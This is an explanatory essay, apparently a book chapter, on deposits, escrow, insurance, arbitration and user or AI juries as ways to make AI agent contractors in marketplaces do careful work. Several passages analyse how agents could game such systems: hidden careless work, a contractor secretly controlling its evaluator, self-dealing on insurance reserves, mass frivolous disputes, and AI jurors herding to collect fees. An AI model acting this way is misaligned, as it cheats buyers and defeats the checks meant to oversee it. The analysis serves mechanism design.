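A contractor who posts a deposit forfeits it if the work is bad. Deposits suit a market full of newcomers because they put money at risk from the first job, before a contractor has any reputation to lose. Buyers can post deposits too, and a platform can promise refunds from its own funds. But someone still has to detect bad work, which is the hard part with credence goods.

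### The contractor's deposit

In the condition for careful work, (d − f)(P + S + R) ≥ c, S is the deposit. In the first example, with a $100 price, an extra cost of $30 for careful work and d − f = 0.2, a contractor without a record had to post a $50 deposit.

A freelancer with one or two jobs can usually afford a $50 deposit on each. An agent contractor that runs 1,000 copies at once would need $50,000, and its principal would rather back all the jobs with a single reserve. Suppose that reserve is $1,000. Careless work on every job saves $30,000 and costs about $20,000 in additional refused payments plus at most $1,000 from the reserve, so it is profitable. With a separate $50 deposit on each job, the expected loss rises to $30,000, which cancels the savings.

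Success also increases the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose good reputation brings it more business. At any point, the agent can keep working honestly or take part of the value it holds and start again with a damaged or new identity. A deposit that grows with the agent's business makes fraud less attractive, but it also raises the cost of honest work and can change how much effort an honest agent puts in.

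### Deposits on both sides

Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari (2018), in *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma*, designed a way to sell a digital file without a third party to settle disputes:

1. The contractor publishes a smart contract containing the price and a fingerprint of the file, and pays in a deposit.
2. The buyer pays in the price and a deposit.
3. The contractor sends the file, encrypted and signed.
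4. The buyer compares the file with the fingerprint, then accepts it or sends the signed message to the smart contract as evidence.
5. If the buyer accepts, the smart contract pays the contractor and returns both deposits. If the buyer complains, the smart contract checks the fingerprint itself and takes the deposit of whoever was wrong.

Suppose the price is $100, the file is worth $120 to the buyer and each side deposits $50. The file already exists, so the contractor has no further costs.

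| Buyer's response | Contractor sent the right file | Contractor sent the wrong file |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | contractor +100, buyer +20 | contractor +100, buyer −100 |
| Complains with the evidence | contractor +100, buyer −30 | contractor −50, buyer 0 |
| Does nothing | contractor −50, buyer −30 | contractor −50, buyer −150 |

A buyer does best by accepting the right file and complaining about the wrong one. A contractor who expects this will earn $100 by sending the right file or lose $50 by sending the wrong one. Honest trade is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that it is the only equilibrium that survives reasoning backward from the buyer's choice, however small the deposits. The buyer's deposit gives the buyer a reason to respond. Without it, a buyer with the right file would end up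 with the same $20 by accepting or by doing nothing, and doing nothing would leave the contractor's money locked.

The game has a weakness even for files, because a contractor can send gibberish. The smart contract cannot determine who is at fault, so it destroys both deposits and the buyer's payment, which costs the contractor $50 and the buyer $150. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari concede that their analysis leaves out people who will take a loss to hurt someone else. Larger deposits may discourage such people, but would also discourage trade.

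The bigger problem is that the buyer must know the fingerprint in advance. This works for an existing dataset, and a proof checker could replace the fingerprint for a mathematical proof. But a security report has no fingerprint until the reviewer writes it.

Suppose the web shop's owner plays the same game with a report instead of a file, and an infallible judge settles complaints. The owner cannot tell a careful report from a careless one and puts the chance of a careless one at 10 percent. Accepting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = $8 on average, and complaining is worth 0.9 × (−30) + 0.1 × 0 = −$27. The owner therefore accepts and pays the contractor $100 either way, so the contractor saves $30 by working carelessly. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari expect the problem to be much harder, and perhaps impossible without a trusted third party, when the buyer cannot check the delivery.

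BitHalo, an earlier scheme, needs no fingerprint because it returns the deposits only when both sides confirm the deal. But a buyer who has paid for a worthless report also loses their $50 deposit if they refuse to confirm, so they have a reason to approve the report even if they see the fault.

### When the platform guarantees the work

A platform can also take on the buyer's risk. *Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) reports a test of this on the freelance site whose inflated ratings Filippas and colleagues studied. From November 2013 to August 2014, the site randomly divided 36,264 hourly job posts into two groups. In one group, buyers saw a badge next to some applicants, promising to refund the first two weeks' pay if the buyer was unhappy. An algorithm chose those applicants based on their experience, skills and bids. The site refunded about $110,000 to some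 600 users.

The guarantee did not bring in more business. About 36 percent of posts led to a hire without it and 37 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Buyers' ratings, private scores and rate of rehiring hardly changed either. But the badge strongly affected whom buyers hired. The researchers estimate that it made up for a bid about 16 percent higher.

A second experiment, with 14,232 posts, compared the guarantee with a badge showing only that the site recommended the applicant. The recommendation worked just as well, so buyers seem to have valued the site's opinion of the applicant more than the money it guaranteed. The site then dropped the guarantees. Two of the three researchers were former employees who held shares in the company, though the result does not favor its product.

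A new marketplace for agents might get a different result. Barach and colleagues argue that recommendations work only if buyers think the platform is competent and has no selfish reason to favour certain sellers. A new site has little data and has earned little trust, so its financial guarantees may influence buyers more than its recommendations.

The guarantee has two limits. The site paid the refunds, so contractors had nothing more to lose unless the site later stopped recommending those whose work led to refunds. Buyers also had to be unhappy to claim, and the web shop's owner isn't unhappy because the report looks tidy.

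### Paid unless the buyer objects

A challenge period reduces checking by treating work as good until somebody objects. In the version Tomašev and colleagues propose, the contractor puts a deposit into escrow before starting. The buyer then has a fixed period to object and must post a matching deposit to do so. If a program cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money. An error found after the period lowers the contractor's reputation score.

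Suppose both deposits for the security review are $100, a forfeited deposit pays for the panel, and the panel never makes a mistake. The reviewer runs a free scanner, spends $50 on the job and submits the six-page report. The owner sees nothing wrong and again puts the chance of careless work at 10 percent. An objection would recover the $100 price one time in ten and lose the $100 deposit nine times in ten, an average loss of $80, so the owner doesn't object. When the period ends, the reviewer gets the deposit back and keeps a profit of $50, compared with $20 for careful work.

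The detection rate d is the chance that the buyer objects to bad work multiplied by the chance that the panel agrees. Here the buyer never objects, so d is zero even though the panel is perfect. A larger deposit discourages objections, because the buyer has to match it. With a $100 deposit, an objection pays only if the buyer is more than 50 percent sure of winning, and with a $500 deposit that threshold rises to 83 percent.

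The same arrangement works well if the owner plants a flaw in the payment code. With the rates used earlier, a careless reviewer misses the flaw 90 percent of the time and a careful one 5 percent. A missed flaw gives the owner evidence to show the panel. Carelessness therefore raises the reviewer's expected loss by (0.9 − 0.05) × $200 = $170, far more than the $30 it saves.

If a break-in happened eight months later, the deposit would already have been returned. At 10 percent interest, locking up $500 costs the contractor $50 for a year, compared with about $1 for a week. Developers discussing the draft by Crapis and colleagues want to cover one kind of late discovery. Under the companion proposal ERC-8210, a buyer could claim against the contractor's locked collateral if the contractor had secretly controlled the evaluator, even if the job was recorded as completed.

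### A test with agents' logs

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working version of agent insurance for rules that a program can check. An agent's provider promises, for example, that the agent will not email anyone outside a list or pay more than a set amount, and backs each promise with a reserve. A user who notices a violation posts a deposit and files a claim. An independent verifier checks the agent's log and settles the claim. If the provider does not hand over a matching log within three days, the user wins.

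Across three benchmarks, the verifier confirmed a violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one and wrongly reported one in 6.7 percent of clean runs. When the agents' software also recorded permissions in a fixed format, these rates rose to 79.8 and 7.4 percent. Detection varied widely across the benchmarks. On customer-service tasks, the verifier confirmed only 18 percent of violating runs without these records and 60 percent with them. If an agent can save $30 by cutting corners on those tasks, and the false-alarm rate is about 2 percent, the records reduce the stake needed to deter this from about $188 to $52.

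Both figures assume that users notice every violation. If they notice only one in four, the stake needed with the better records rises to about $200. The agents ran on fairly weak models, and language models supplied most of the labels for what counted as a violation, so the rates are rough.

The system costs less than a cent per session in transaction fees, but a provider can break its own promise in sessions that it runs itself and pay the reserve back to its own wallet before real users claim. The rules also concern only an agent's actions, so a reviewer that opened every payment file but understood none of them would still keep its promise.

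### What deposits cost honest people

Large deposits keep out good contractors who have little money. Those who can pay still risk having good work rejected by mistake. On a $100 job with a $500 deposit, a contractor would then lose both the fee and the deposit, or $600. At a normal profit of $20 per job, it takes 30 jobs to earn that back.

Matching deposits also keep poor buyers from objecting. A contractor that knows a buyer cannot raise $500 can send that buyer bad work without risking a challenge. Tomašev and colleagues worry that reliable checking could become a luxury, and suggest a minimum level of reliability for every user.

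A rich buyer has the opposite advantage, because it can threaten to object to good work unless the contractor gives a discount. Suppose each deposit is $100 and the panel wrongly sides with the buyer in 10 percent of objections to good work. An objection then costs the contractor $20 on average, so it may agree to a $15 discount to avoid one. If 19 of 20 contractors agree, the buyer collects $285. Objecting to the last one's work, to keep the threat credible, costs the buyer $80 on average, which leaves it about $205 ahead.

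A smaller buyer's deposit does not solve this. With a $12 deposit, a buyer who is about 11 percent sure of winning can afford to object, which helps honest buyers. But objecting to good work then costs the buyer an average of only 80 cents, so threatening to object costs almost nothing. A more accurate panel helps on both counts. If it wrongly sides with the buyer only 1 percent of the time, an objection costs a careful contractor $2 on average, so a buyer can extort little.

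### Who pays when an agent owns nothing

An agent may control a cryptocurrency wallet, but someone else supplied the money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, points out that agents have no legal identity, cannot enter binding contracts and cannot be sued. Xu proposes that an agent without assets could stake its reputation as collateral. That adds nothing to the condition, because R already represents reputation, and damaging the agent's reputation does not refund the buyer.

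The money therefore has to come from the principal, but the rules on this are still unclear. In *When Your AI Calls The Insurer's AI, Who Owns The Mistake?*, Hinton (2026) asked Amrish Singh, who runs a company that supplies AI agents to insurers, about an airline's wrong automated email. Singh regarded it as the airline's own professional error because the AI was working for the airline, but Hinton still describes who pays as unsettled.

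The principal can expect little compensation from the company that supplies the model. According to Hua and colleagues, OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms limit liability to twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that limit, a contractor that spends $200 a month on a model could recover at most $2,400, however large the buyer's loss.

Subcontracting makes it even harder to determine who should pay. Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed points in a chain of agents where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority. Accepting liability covers losses only up to the amount that the agent's principal can pay.

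Insurers have begun to sell cover to businesses that use AI agents. In November 2026 Cowbell launched a policy for small and medium-sized US firms. It covers a firm's own losses and claims by others, including when an agent exceeds its authority or produces inaccurate output (Bacudo, 2026, *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*). It fills gaps left by ordinary policies, which increasingly exclude AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). A firm whose agent sold a bad security report might be able to claim, but only after the buyer had discovered the problem.

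The Agentic Risk Standard, described in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), builds insurance into the transaction. It relies on escrow alone when the buyer risks only the fee. If the agent also handles the buyer's money, an underwriter can promise to cover losses in return for a premium, and may ask the contractor for collateral. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars, with a premium of 20 cents and collateral of $1. If the contractor refuses to post the collateral, the job goes ahead only if a human accepts the full risk.

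The premium depends on how well the underwriter can predict the contractor's failures. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 per job and loses it on 2 percent of jobs. An underwriter that misses a fifth of the failures and wrongly predicts failure on 5 percent of the successful jobs would, by their formula, estimate the risk at 6.5 percent. Without collateral, it would charge at least $65 per job to cover an average loss of $20.

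Insurance can also weaken the incentive to work carefully. Take a $100 job with a $200 deposit and d − f = 0.15. Careful work reduces the contractor's expected loss by 0.15 × ($100 + $200) = $45, more than the $30 saved by carelessness. If an insurer refunds 80 percent of any lost deposit, that reduction falls to 0.15 × ($100 + $40) = $21, and carelessness is again more profitable. Insurers therefore have a reason to check some work themselves. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

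### More money or better checks?

A deposit multiplies the effect of verification and cannot replace it, so no deposit helps when d = f. Even when d is higher than f, the condition leaves out whether a careful contractor would still take the job. Let m be the profit on careful work when the buyer always pays, here $20. A careful contractor without future earnings at stake stays only if f(P + S) ≤ m, and works carefully only if (d − f)(P + S) ≥ c. Some deposit can satisfy both only if

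**d/f ≥ 1 + c/m**

For the security review, this ratio is 1 + 30/20 = 2.5.

| d | f | Deposit needed | Careful contractor's profit per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | $67 | $17 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | $150 | $0 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | $200 | −$10 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | $650 | $12.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | $1,400 | −$25 |

A deposit can make up for infrequent checks but not for inaccurate ones. Checking only a random share of deliveries lowers the chance of catching bad work (d) and the chance of refusing good work (f) in the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. An evaluator that catches only one bad job in 20 can be good enough if it almost never refuses good work, but one that catches four in 20 can be useless if it refuses good jobs half as often as bad ones.

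Deposits should work for agents wherever a program can check the work, such as whether code passes hidden tests or a report mentions a planted flaw. The principal should post a separate deposit for each job, in proportion to its price, and the buyer's software should run the check and object automatically if the work fails. A marketplace should measure d and f before setting the amount, and require no deposit when the ratio is too low. For a security review with no planted flaw, the money would be better spent on a second reviewer who can read payment code.

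## Mediation and paid arbitration

Escrowed money and deposits go to the right party only if whoever judges the work judges it correctly. When the buyer and the contractor disagree, a platform may offer mediation, which is help reaching a settlement that either side can refuse. Some also offer arbitration, a decision by a neutral third party that binds both. An accurate appeal raises the detection rate d and lowers the false-rejection rate f. But it costs money, and in small cases one side often gives up because of the fee before a third party has looked at the work.

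### A dispute on Upwork

Suppose the web shop's owner finds the $100 security review too thin and ends the contract without paying, and the reviewer objects. Upwork then takes them through these stages:

| Stage | Time allowed | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor files a dispute | 7 days | The buyer gets the money |
| The buyer answers | 5 days | The contractor gets the money |
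| Upwork proposes a solution | Usually 2 days | – |
| Both sides accept or reject it | 2 days | Silence counts as a rejection |
| Each side decides whether to pay for arbitration | 7 days | The buyer gets the money |
| An outside arbitrator decides | About 30 days | – |

If only one side pays for arbitration, that side gets the escrowed money. If both pay and everyone uses all the time allowed, the case lasts about 53 days.

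Upwork asks the buyer for a reason, an account of the agreement and supporting documents, and does not allow changes to this answer after submission. Its disputes team compares what the two sides agreed with what the contractor delivered and when. The team does not consider opinions about quality. The owner would therefore have a better case if the milestone had required the reviewer to name every file examined, because the team could check whether the payment files were on the list.

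Upwork leaves arbitration, the last stage of a dispute, to Brief, an independent company. Users agree in advance that its award is final, according to ConductAtlas' *Arbitrator award is final and enforceable by court*, and Upwork suspends the account of anyone who doesn't comply. When no money is left in escrow, however, a party that wants arbitration can pay both shares of the fee to get a binding decision. If neither side pays, the case closes and the money stays where it is.

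Upwork emails the parties the arbitration fee. They usually split it evenly, and Upwork contributes only if the contract is worth more than $20,000. It used to contribute to much smaller cases. Mohamed Amine B (2021), a freelancer posting on Upwork's forum, quoted a message that asked the freelancer and the buyer for $291 each, with Upwork paying a third share, in a dispute over a $200 milestone. The freelancer wanted half and the buyer would agree to a quarter, so they were $50 apart and faced $582 in combined fees, which neither would get back whatever the outcome.

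Disputes seem to be fairly rare. In another thread on the forum, *Dispute arbitration, where Freelancers lose*, a freelancer says that, according to Upwork, less than 3 percent of contracts lead to a dispute, though this is second-hand.

Other platforms decide disputes themselves. According to Workana's *What is arbitration and how can it be resolved?*, the company acts as the arbitrator and decides what percentage of the escrowed money goes to each side. The parties then depend on the fairness of a company that makes money from their transactions.

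### How the fee settles small cases

Let V be the milestone, F each side's share of the arbitration fee and q the chance that the arbitrator would side with the contractor. Assume that the winner gets the whole milestone. The buyer gets the money if neither side pays, so it is the contractor who has to make the first move. Once the contractor has paid, a buyer who does nothing loses V. A buyer who pays too spends F for a chance of 1 − q to get V back, and should contest the case only if

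**(1 − q)V > F**

The contractor's result also depends on whether Upwork refunds the fee to a party that pays when the other doesn't. Its arbitration page doesn't mention a refund. On the forum, a member, Petra R, told Chanika D (2020) that a contractor in this position gets back the fee as well as the escrowed money, and told Claire B that the same is true for a buyer. But the American Arbitration Association (AAA) was still handling Upwork's cases in 2021, so the rule may have changed when Upwork moved to Brief.

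The table covers both possibilities for a fee share of $150 and a contractor with a 70 percent chance of winning.

| Milestone (V) | Buyer's average gain from contesting | Contractor's gain from paying, with refund | Contractor's gain from paying, without refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 − 150 = −$120 | +$100 | −$50 |
| $400 | 120 − 150 = −$30 | +$400 | +$250 |
| $1,000 | 300 − 150 = +$150 | +$550 | +$550 |

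When $1,000 is in dispute, the buyer contests the claim. The contractor then wins $700 on average and pays $150 for arbitration. The refund makes no difference because both sides have paid.

For a $100 milestone, the refund determines who wins, regardless of the quality of the work. With the refund, the contractor pays its $150 share of the fee and collects the milestone, because even a buyer certain to win would give up rather than spend $150 to recover $100. Without it, the contractor would have to spend $150 to collect $100, so the contractor drops the case and the buyer keeps the money. The same is true for any milestone smaller than one side's share of the fee.

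Weak claims can succeed on slightly larger milestones too. On a $200 milestone, a contractor with only a 30 percent chance of winning can pay for arbitration and expect the buyer to give up, because the buyer's 70 percent chance of recovering $200 is worth $140, less than the $150 it costs to contest.

People don't always calculate like this. An angry buyer may spend $150 to keep a bad contractor from getting $100, and a contractor who fears such a buyer will not start arbitration. An agent buyer told to minimise its costs would give up every time, and contractors that noticed this could get paid for worthless work. Its principal could prevent this by telling it to contest every bad delivery regardless of cost and letting contractors know. A contractor with a 10 percent chance of winning would then lose an average of $140 by taking a $100 milestone to arbitration, so the buyer would seldom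 have to carry out the threat.

Mediation is more useful for large sums. In a $1,000 dispute, arbitration leaves the contractor with $550 on average and the buyer with $150, with the other $300 going to fees. Both do better with any settlement that gives the contractor between $550 and $850, and Upwork's free proposal can provide one. At $400, a contractor who expects to get a refund and expects the buyer to give up has no reason to accept less than the full amount.

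A party can also exploit the payment deadline. Upwork now describes a single seven-day period for both sides. If Upwork gives no extra time after one side pays, a contractor can pay in the last minute and win before the buyer can respond. Under the older terms that Ronak P (2018) quoted on the forum, the other side had five business days after a notice of arbitration, though Upwork suspended the account of anyone who missed that deadline.

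If only one party pays for arbitration, Upwork gives that party the escrowed money. This prevents stalemates like the one in a case that reached the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Twitter refused to pay the fees that the arbitration firm JAMS had assigned to it, JAMS would not appoint arbitrators without the money, and the proceedings stopped. The people with claims against Twitter asked the courts to force it to arbitrate, but the appeals court left questions about unpaid fees to the arbitrator or the arbitration firm.

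### Who employs the mediator

A platform or agency that handles disputes has its own interests in the outcome. *Resolving disputes in mediated “gig” work* (Corporaal and Lehdonvirta, 2024) compared two American companies between 2017 and 2019, a staffing agency that placed contractors in clients' offices and an online platform for skilled remote work.

At the agency, the account managers who handled most disputes also earned commission on what their clients spent. They usually heard about a problem from the client and often acted on the client's version alone. One manager described cases in which the client was at fault but the contractor had to leave anyway. The agency had no set procedure for disputes and kept no formal record of them.

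The platform employed 28 freelancers to handle disputes. Its software assigned them cases at random. They earned an hourly wage and had a target of 40 cases a week. They could read all the messages between the two sides and, for hourly contracts, the contractor's work diary. Buyers and contractors both paid the platform fees, so it wanted to keep both.

Corporaal and Lehdonvirta conclude that an intermediary's impartiality depends mainly on how its marketplace works, and that the platform was neutral while the agency favored clients. Their evidence is about procedure, and they did not check whether the platform's decisions were right. They interviewed the people who handled disputes but not the contractors, and could speak to only three such people at the agency. Even a neutral process does little for contractors who are afraid to use it, like those in research they cite who gave up a project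 and returned the money because they feared a bad rating.

Marketplaces for agents may not stay neutral. If a few companies run most of the agent buyers, a marketplace would lose a large part of its income if one of them left, which puts it in much the same position as the agency. The advice in a summary of the study by the Rotterdam School of Management (2025) would help then. It includes keeping dispute handling apart from sales, assigning cases at random and publishing anonymous data on outcomes. An agent could use such data to estimate q before it pays a fee.

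### Disputes instead of ratings

A buyer who can get a bad job put right has less need to find a proven contractor. Burtch, Hong and Kumar (2021), in *When Does Dispute Resolution Substitute for a Reputation System?*, studied hiring decisions before and after a large freelance platform introduced dispute resolution. Afterwards, buyers gave less weight to how many ratings a contractor had. The change was greatest for work that an outsider could judge objectively, such as data entry, and smaller for creative work such as logo design.

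That is encouraging for agent contractors, most of which are new and have few ratings. But the study measured what buyers relied on when they hired, so it does not show that disputes protected them. An outsider can judge only part of a security review, which places it between data entry and a logo.

*Cooperation Without Enforcement?* (Bakos and Dellarocas, 2011) compares ratings with lawsuits in a mathematical model. In the model, ratings are the less efficient way to induce any given level of effort. They improve matters only where lawsuits work badly because they are too expensive, the damages are too low or the courts make too many mistakes. Ratings can also be worth using despite being less efficient when buyers need to find out which contractors are good. A lawsuit or its equivalent clearly costs too much when the job is worth $100 and the fee is $150, so platforms have a reason to keep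 some kind of record, however efficient arbitration may be in theory.

An early draft by Bakos and Dellarocas (2002) also works out when a buyer will sue. Suppose that damages are $100, and the court sides with the buyer in 80 percent of cases over bad work and 10 percent of cases over good work. Each side pays its own legal costs, whoever wins. For simplicity, assume that careful work is always good and careless work is always bad.

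| Cost of a case to each side | When the buyer sues | What a contractor saves per job by working carefully |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | Never | $0 |
| $20 | Only over bad work | $100 |
| $5 | Always | $70 |

If a case costs $90, a buyer who received bad work would spend more than the $80 it could expect to win. If a case costs $5, even a buyer who received good work will file one, because a 10 percent chance of winning $100 is worth $10. A careful contractor then pays an average of $15 per job in case costs and mistaken awards, out of a $20 profit in the security review example. Claims can therefore be too cheap as well as too expensive, and agents are likely to make them very cheap.

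### A record of what the agents agreed

Arbitrators need to know what the parties agreed, and agents that trade without people may leave no reliable record. In June 2026 the AAA and Integra Ledger, a company that uses blockchains to secure legal documents, launched a free standard for keeping one. American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how it works:

1. The seller publishes the terms of the deal where a buying agent can find them, and quotes their fingerprint.
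2. The buying agent reads the terms and checks that they match the fingerprint.
3. If the agent goes ahead, the fingerprint goes on record with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. In a dispute, either side recalculates the fingerprint from its copy and compares it with the one on record.

If the terms for the security review had listed the payment files, the reviewer could not later claim that those files were outside the job. The terms can also name the law that applies and how to settle disputes. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, explains in the association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that the standard does not require a dispute clause. The standard also leaves open whether the contractor did the work properly and whether an agent had the authority to accept the terms.

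McCormack gives an example in which a configuration error leads a manufacturer's purchasing agent to accept terms that make the manufacturer cover claims against its suppliers, even those the suppliers caused. The agent completes 12,000 purchases over a weekend. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual, which ratifies most of the deals without anyone having read them. A perfect record of the terms would shorten the legal argument, but it could well help the suppliers more than the manufacturer.

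The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says that the standard does not make an agreement enforceable. In the United States, however, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act already allows software agents to form contracts with each other, even if no person reviewed the terms. According to the draft website of the Legal Context Protocol, courts in more than 170 countries can enforce an AAA award. But an award is useful only against a person or company with assets, and an agent cannot be sued. The AAA's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* explains that legal systems depend on establishing who took part, what they intended and who can answer for the result. An agent's terms should therefore always name its principal.

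Arbitration bodies have started to adapt their procedures to automation. The AAA has launched APIs that let parties with many cases file documents and receive updates through software, according to LegalTechTalk's *American Arbitration Association Launches APIs for Case Administration*. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA also has an AI arbitrator, but only for two-party construction disputes decided entirely on documents. So an agent can already file claims quickly, but it may struggle to get a small one decided at a reasonable price.

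### When filing costs nothing

Upwork allows few agents to test its dispute system. According to ConductAtlas, the beta rules Upwork introduced in July 2026 let users' agents search for jobs and draft messages or proposals, but not sign contracts or move money. A person would therefore still have to pay any arbitration fee, a check that would be missing from a marketplace where agents trade on their own.

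Agents would probably file far more disputes than people do. An agent can write a complaint with evidence attached in seconds, and stress doesn't deter it. The platform that Corporaal and Lehdonvirta studied spent more than $50 on a typical case. At $50 a case, disputes cost an average of $1.50 per contract if 3 percent of contracts lead to one. If agents disputed one job in five, the average would be $10, the entire 10 percent commission on a $100 job. The platform's 28 handlers could deal with about 1,120 cases a week, and a single agent could file that many in an hour.

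The platform's treatment of small disputes would be especially easy to exploit. When a contract was worth less than $50, the handler refunded the buyer and gave the contractor a credit from the platform's own funds. That rule is sensible and generous when people seldom complain, but an agent buyer could dispute every $49 job and get the work for free, and anyone who secretly controlled both sides could collect a credit each time.

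A dispute fee that is refunded to buyers who win would work like the buyer's deposit in a challenge period. With the court in the example above, a $15 fee makes it unprofitable to dispute good work on a $100 job, and costs a buyer with a justified complaint only $3 on average. But if the court sides with the buyer on 50 percent of bad work and 40 percent of good work, the fee must be at least $67 to deter unjustified claims, and at $100 even justified claims are no longer profitable.

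Complete logs would help keep down the cost of each decision. If the contractor didn't write the log alone, a program can use it to confirm when the work arrived, which files the contractor opened and whether the tests passed. Upwork's disputes team already limits itself to questions like these. In such disputes, a marketplace can replace mediation with a fixed rule that immediately proposes how to split the payment, and let the agents accept the split or keep bargaining. Even with a log, a mediator finds it no easier than the buyer to judge the quality of the work.

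Losing a dispute by missing a deadline is a harsh rule for agents. People miss deadlines one at a time, and GigRadar, which trains agencies to sell on Upwork, warns that most agencies don't watch their inboxes closely enough at weekends. An agent answers at any hour, but if it crashes, it can miss every deadline that day. A contractor with 200 open disputes over $100 jobs would lose $20,000 in one outage, and a dishonest opponent could file all its claims as soon as the agent stopped responding. The marketplace should notify the principal through a separate channel and allow one extension before it awards the money by default. Courts sometimes forgive a delay. Clark Hill's *California employers gain relief in arbitration fee deadline ruling* (2025) reports that California employers no longer automatically lose the right to arbitrate when they pay the fee late.

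Outside arbitration by people should remain available for large jobs. The milestone must be worth at least $3,000 for the two $150 shares to total no more than a tenth of the sum in dispute. Small claims can reach that size if they are combined. If one contractor sold the same careless security review to 40 web shops at $100 each, no shop would pay for arbitration alone, but all 40 could share one expert in a single $4,000 case. Their agents could find each other through the marketplace's records. The principal behind the contractor would then have to answer for the whole pattern, which no single $100 dispute would have exposed.

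## Juries of users and panels of AI models

A professional arbitrator costs more than most small jobs are worth, so some platforms let a group of users settle disputes by vote. Several companies now want AI models to do the voting. A group can be more accurate than any of its members, but only if the members make different mistakes. Juries of people partly meet this condition, but AI models on a panel mostly make the same mistakes.

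### The public jury at Taobao

In 2012, the Chinese company Alibaba opened a public jury for its shopping sites Taobao and Tmall. If a buyer complains that goods don't match their description and the seller refuses a refund, the buyer can take the case to customer service or to the jury. Jurors are volunteers who have used the site for more than a year, have a good credit history and have passed an exam on the type of case. They read both sides' evidence without seeing any names and vote separately. The first side to reach the required number of votes wins. Jurors are unpaid but earn experience points for each case, whether or not they voted with the majority.

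In *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, Kwan, Yang and Zhang analysed all 618,329 of these refund disputes from June 2016 to February 2018, in which about 155,500 jurors cast 6.2 million votes. When seven votes were enough to win, the median case took 73 minutes from submission to verdict, while customer service usually took three or four days. When Taobao required 16 votes, the median rose to 22 hours.

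Four in five jurors were buyers, and many sellers complained that the jury was biased against them. The software assigned cases at random, so Kwan and colleagues could compare how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Jurors who were sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. That is a relative difference of about a tenth, since only 40 percent of all votes went to sellers. The gap was a third wider when the first votes were split. It also grew after jurors had seen their own side lose more often than they thought fair, so showing jurors the results can make them more partisan.

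Experience nearly removed the bias. The gap was 23 points among jurors with no experience but 1.3 points at the experience level behind the median vote, which was more than 10,000 cases judged. The most active tenth of jurors cast over 90 percent of the votes, which limited beginners' influence. In a simulation based on these figures, bias changed at most about 2 percent of outcomes.

Larger juries did little to reduce the effect of bias. Requiring 16 votes instead of seven more than doubled the votes per case but cut the number of outcomes changed by bias by only 4 to 17 percent, because the additional jurors were less experienced. Recruiting twice as many new jurors made the problem worse. The effect of bias fell much more, by 41 to 71 percent, when a case was shown only to experienced jurors once its first five votes had split three to two.

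These results concern bias, and nobody knows which verdicts were right. An impartial juror can still be wrong, so the data cannot be used to estimate a detection rate d or a false-rejection rate f. The jurors were also judging ordinary shopping complaints, which they understood from their own purchases. If the web shop's owner took the $100 security review to a jury of other shop owners, they would all see the same tidy report, and the owner would learn nothing new from a unanimous vote for the reviewer.

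### When a platform gives up the decision

A platform may also be a poor judge because it has money at stake. *Should Gig Platforms Decentralize Dispute Resolution?* (Lee and Cui, 2023) compares a platform that decides disputes itself with one that leaves them to a paid jury of users. The platform takes its commission from the contractor's pay, so it earns one on a disputed job only if the contractor wins.

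In the working-paper version of *Should Gig Platforms Decentralize Dispute Resolution?*, whoever judges the work sees its quality with a random error of up to σ in either direction. The contractor wins if the work appears to reach a threshold. A fair judge would use the industry standard y, but the platform sets a lower one:

**k = y − γp/(4σθ)**

Here p is the price, γ the commission rate and θ measures how much the platform suffers for departing from the standard.

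Suppose the price is $100, the commission 10 percent, the standard 100 and σ is 20. Each point the platform takes off its threshold raises the contractor's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 25 cents in expected commission. With θ = 0.025, once the threshold is down to 95, each further point would harm the platform's reputation by more than that gain, so the platform stops there. A contractor who delivers work of quality 95 then wins half of disputes decided by the platform, but would win only 37.5 percent before a jury that applies the standard.

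A stricter judge is more profitable for the platform when contractors are skilled enough to meet the higher standard, because buyers pay more for their work and the platform's commission grows. Less skilled contractors lose more disputes and may leave, so the platform earns more by judging their cases itself. Lee and Cui find that the jury also loses its advantage when buyers are very strict or the quality of the finished work is hard to predict. They expect juries to suit standard tasks such as house cleaning better than design work.

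A market for agents currently looks more like the second case. Most agent contractors have short records, and the quality of long jobs varies, so a marketplace that follows its own interest will probably keep deciding disputes itself and favor contractors. This bias is a prediction of the model, though, and the freelance platform's procedures seemed neutral in the interviews by Corporaal and Lehdonvirta.

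The jurors in the model pay to take part, and those who vote with the majority share the pot, so they might vote for whichever side they expect to win. This doesn't happen in the model because jurors feel some guilt about an unjust vote, and their impressions of the work differ enough that nobody can predict the others' votes. Without guilt or varied impressions, honest voting remains possible, but so does a jury in which everyone always votes for the contractor because they expect the others to. AI jurors that care only about their fees and all run on the same AI model would have neither safeguard.

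### Jurors paid to agree

Kleros, a dispute service that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, pays its jurors in a similar way. *Accord* (2026), which proposes a rival system, explains the steps:

1. Would-be jurors deposit Kleros's own digital token in one of several specialised courts.
2. When a dispute arrives, the software draws jurors at random, with chances in proportion to their deposits.
3. Jurors submit sealed votes and open them later, so nobody can copy a vote.
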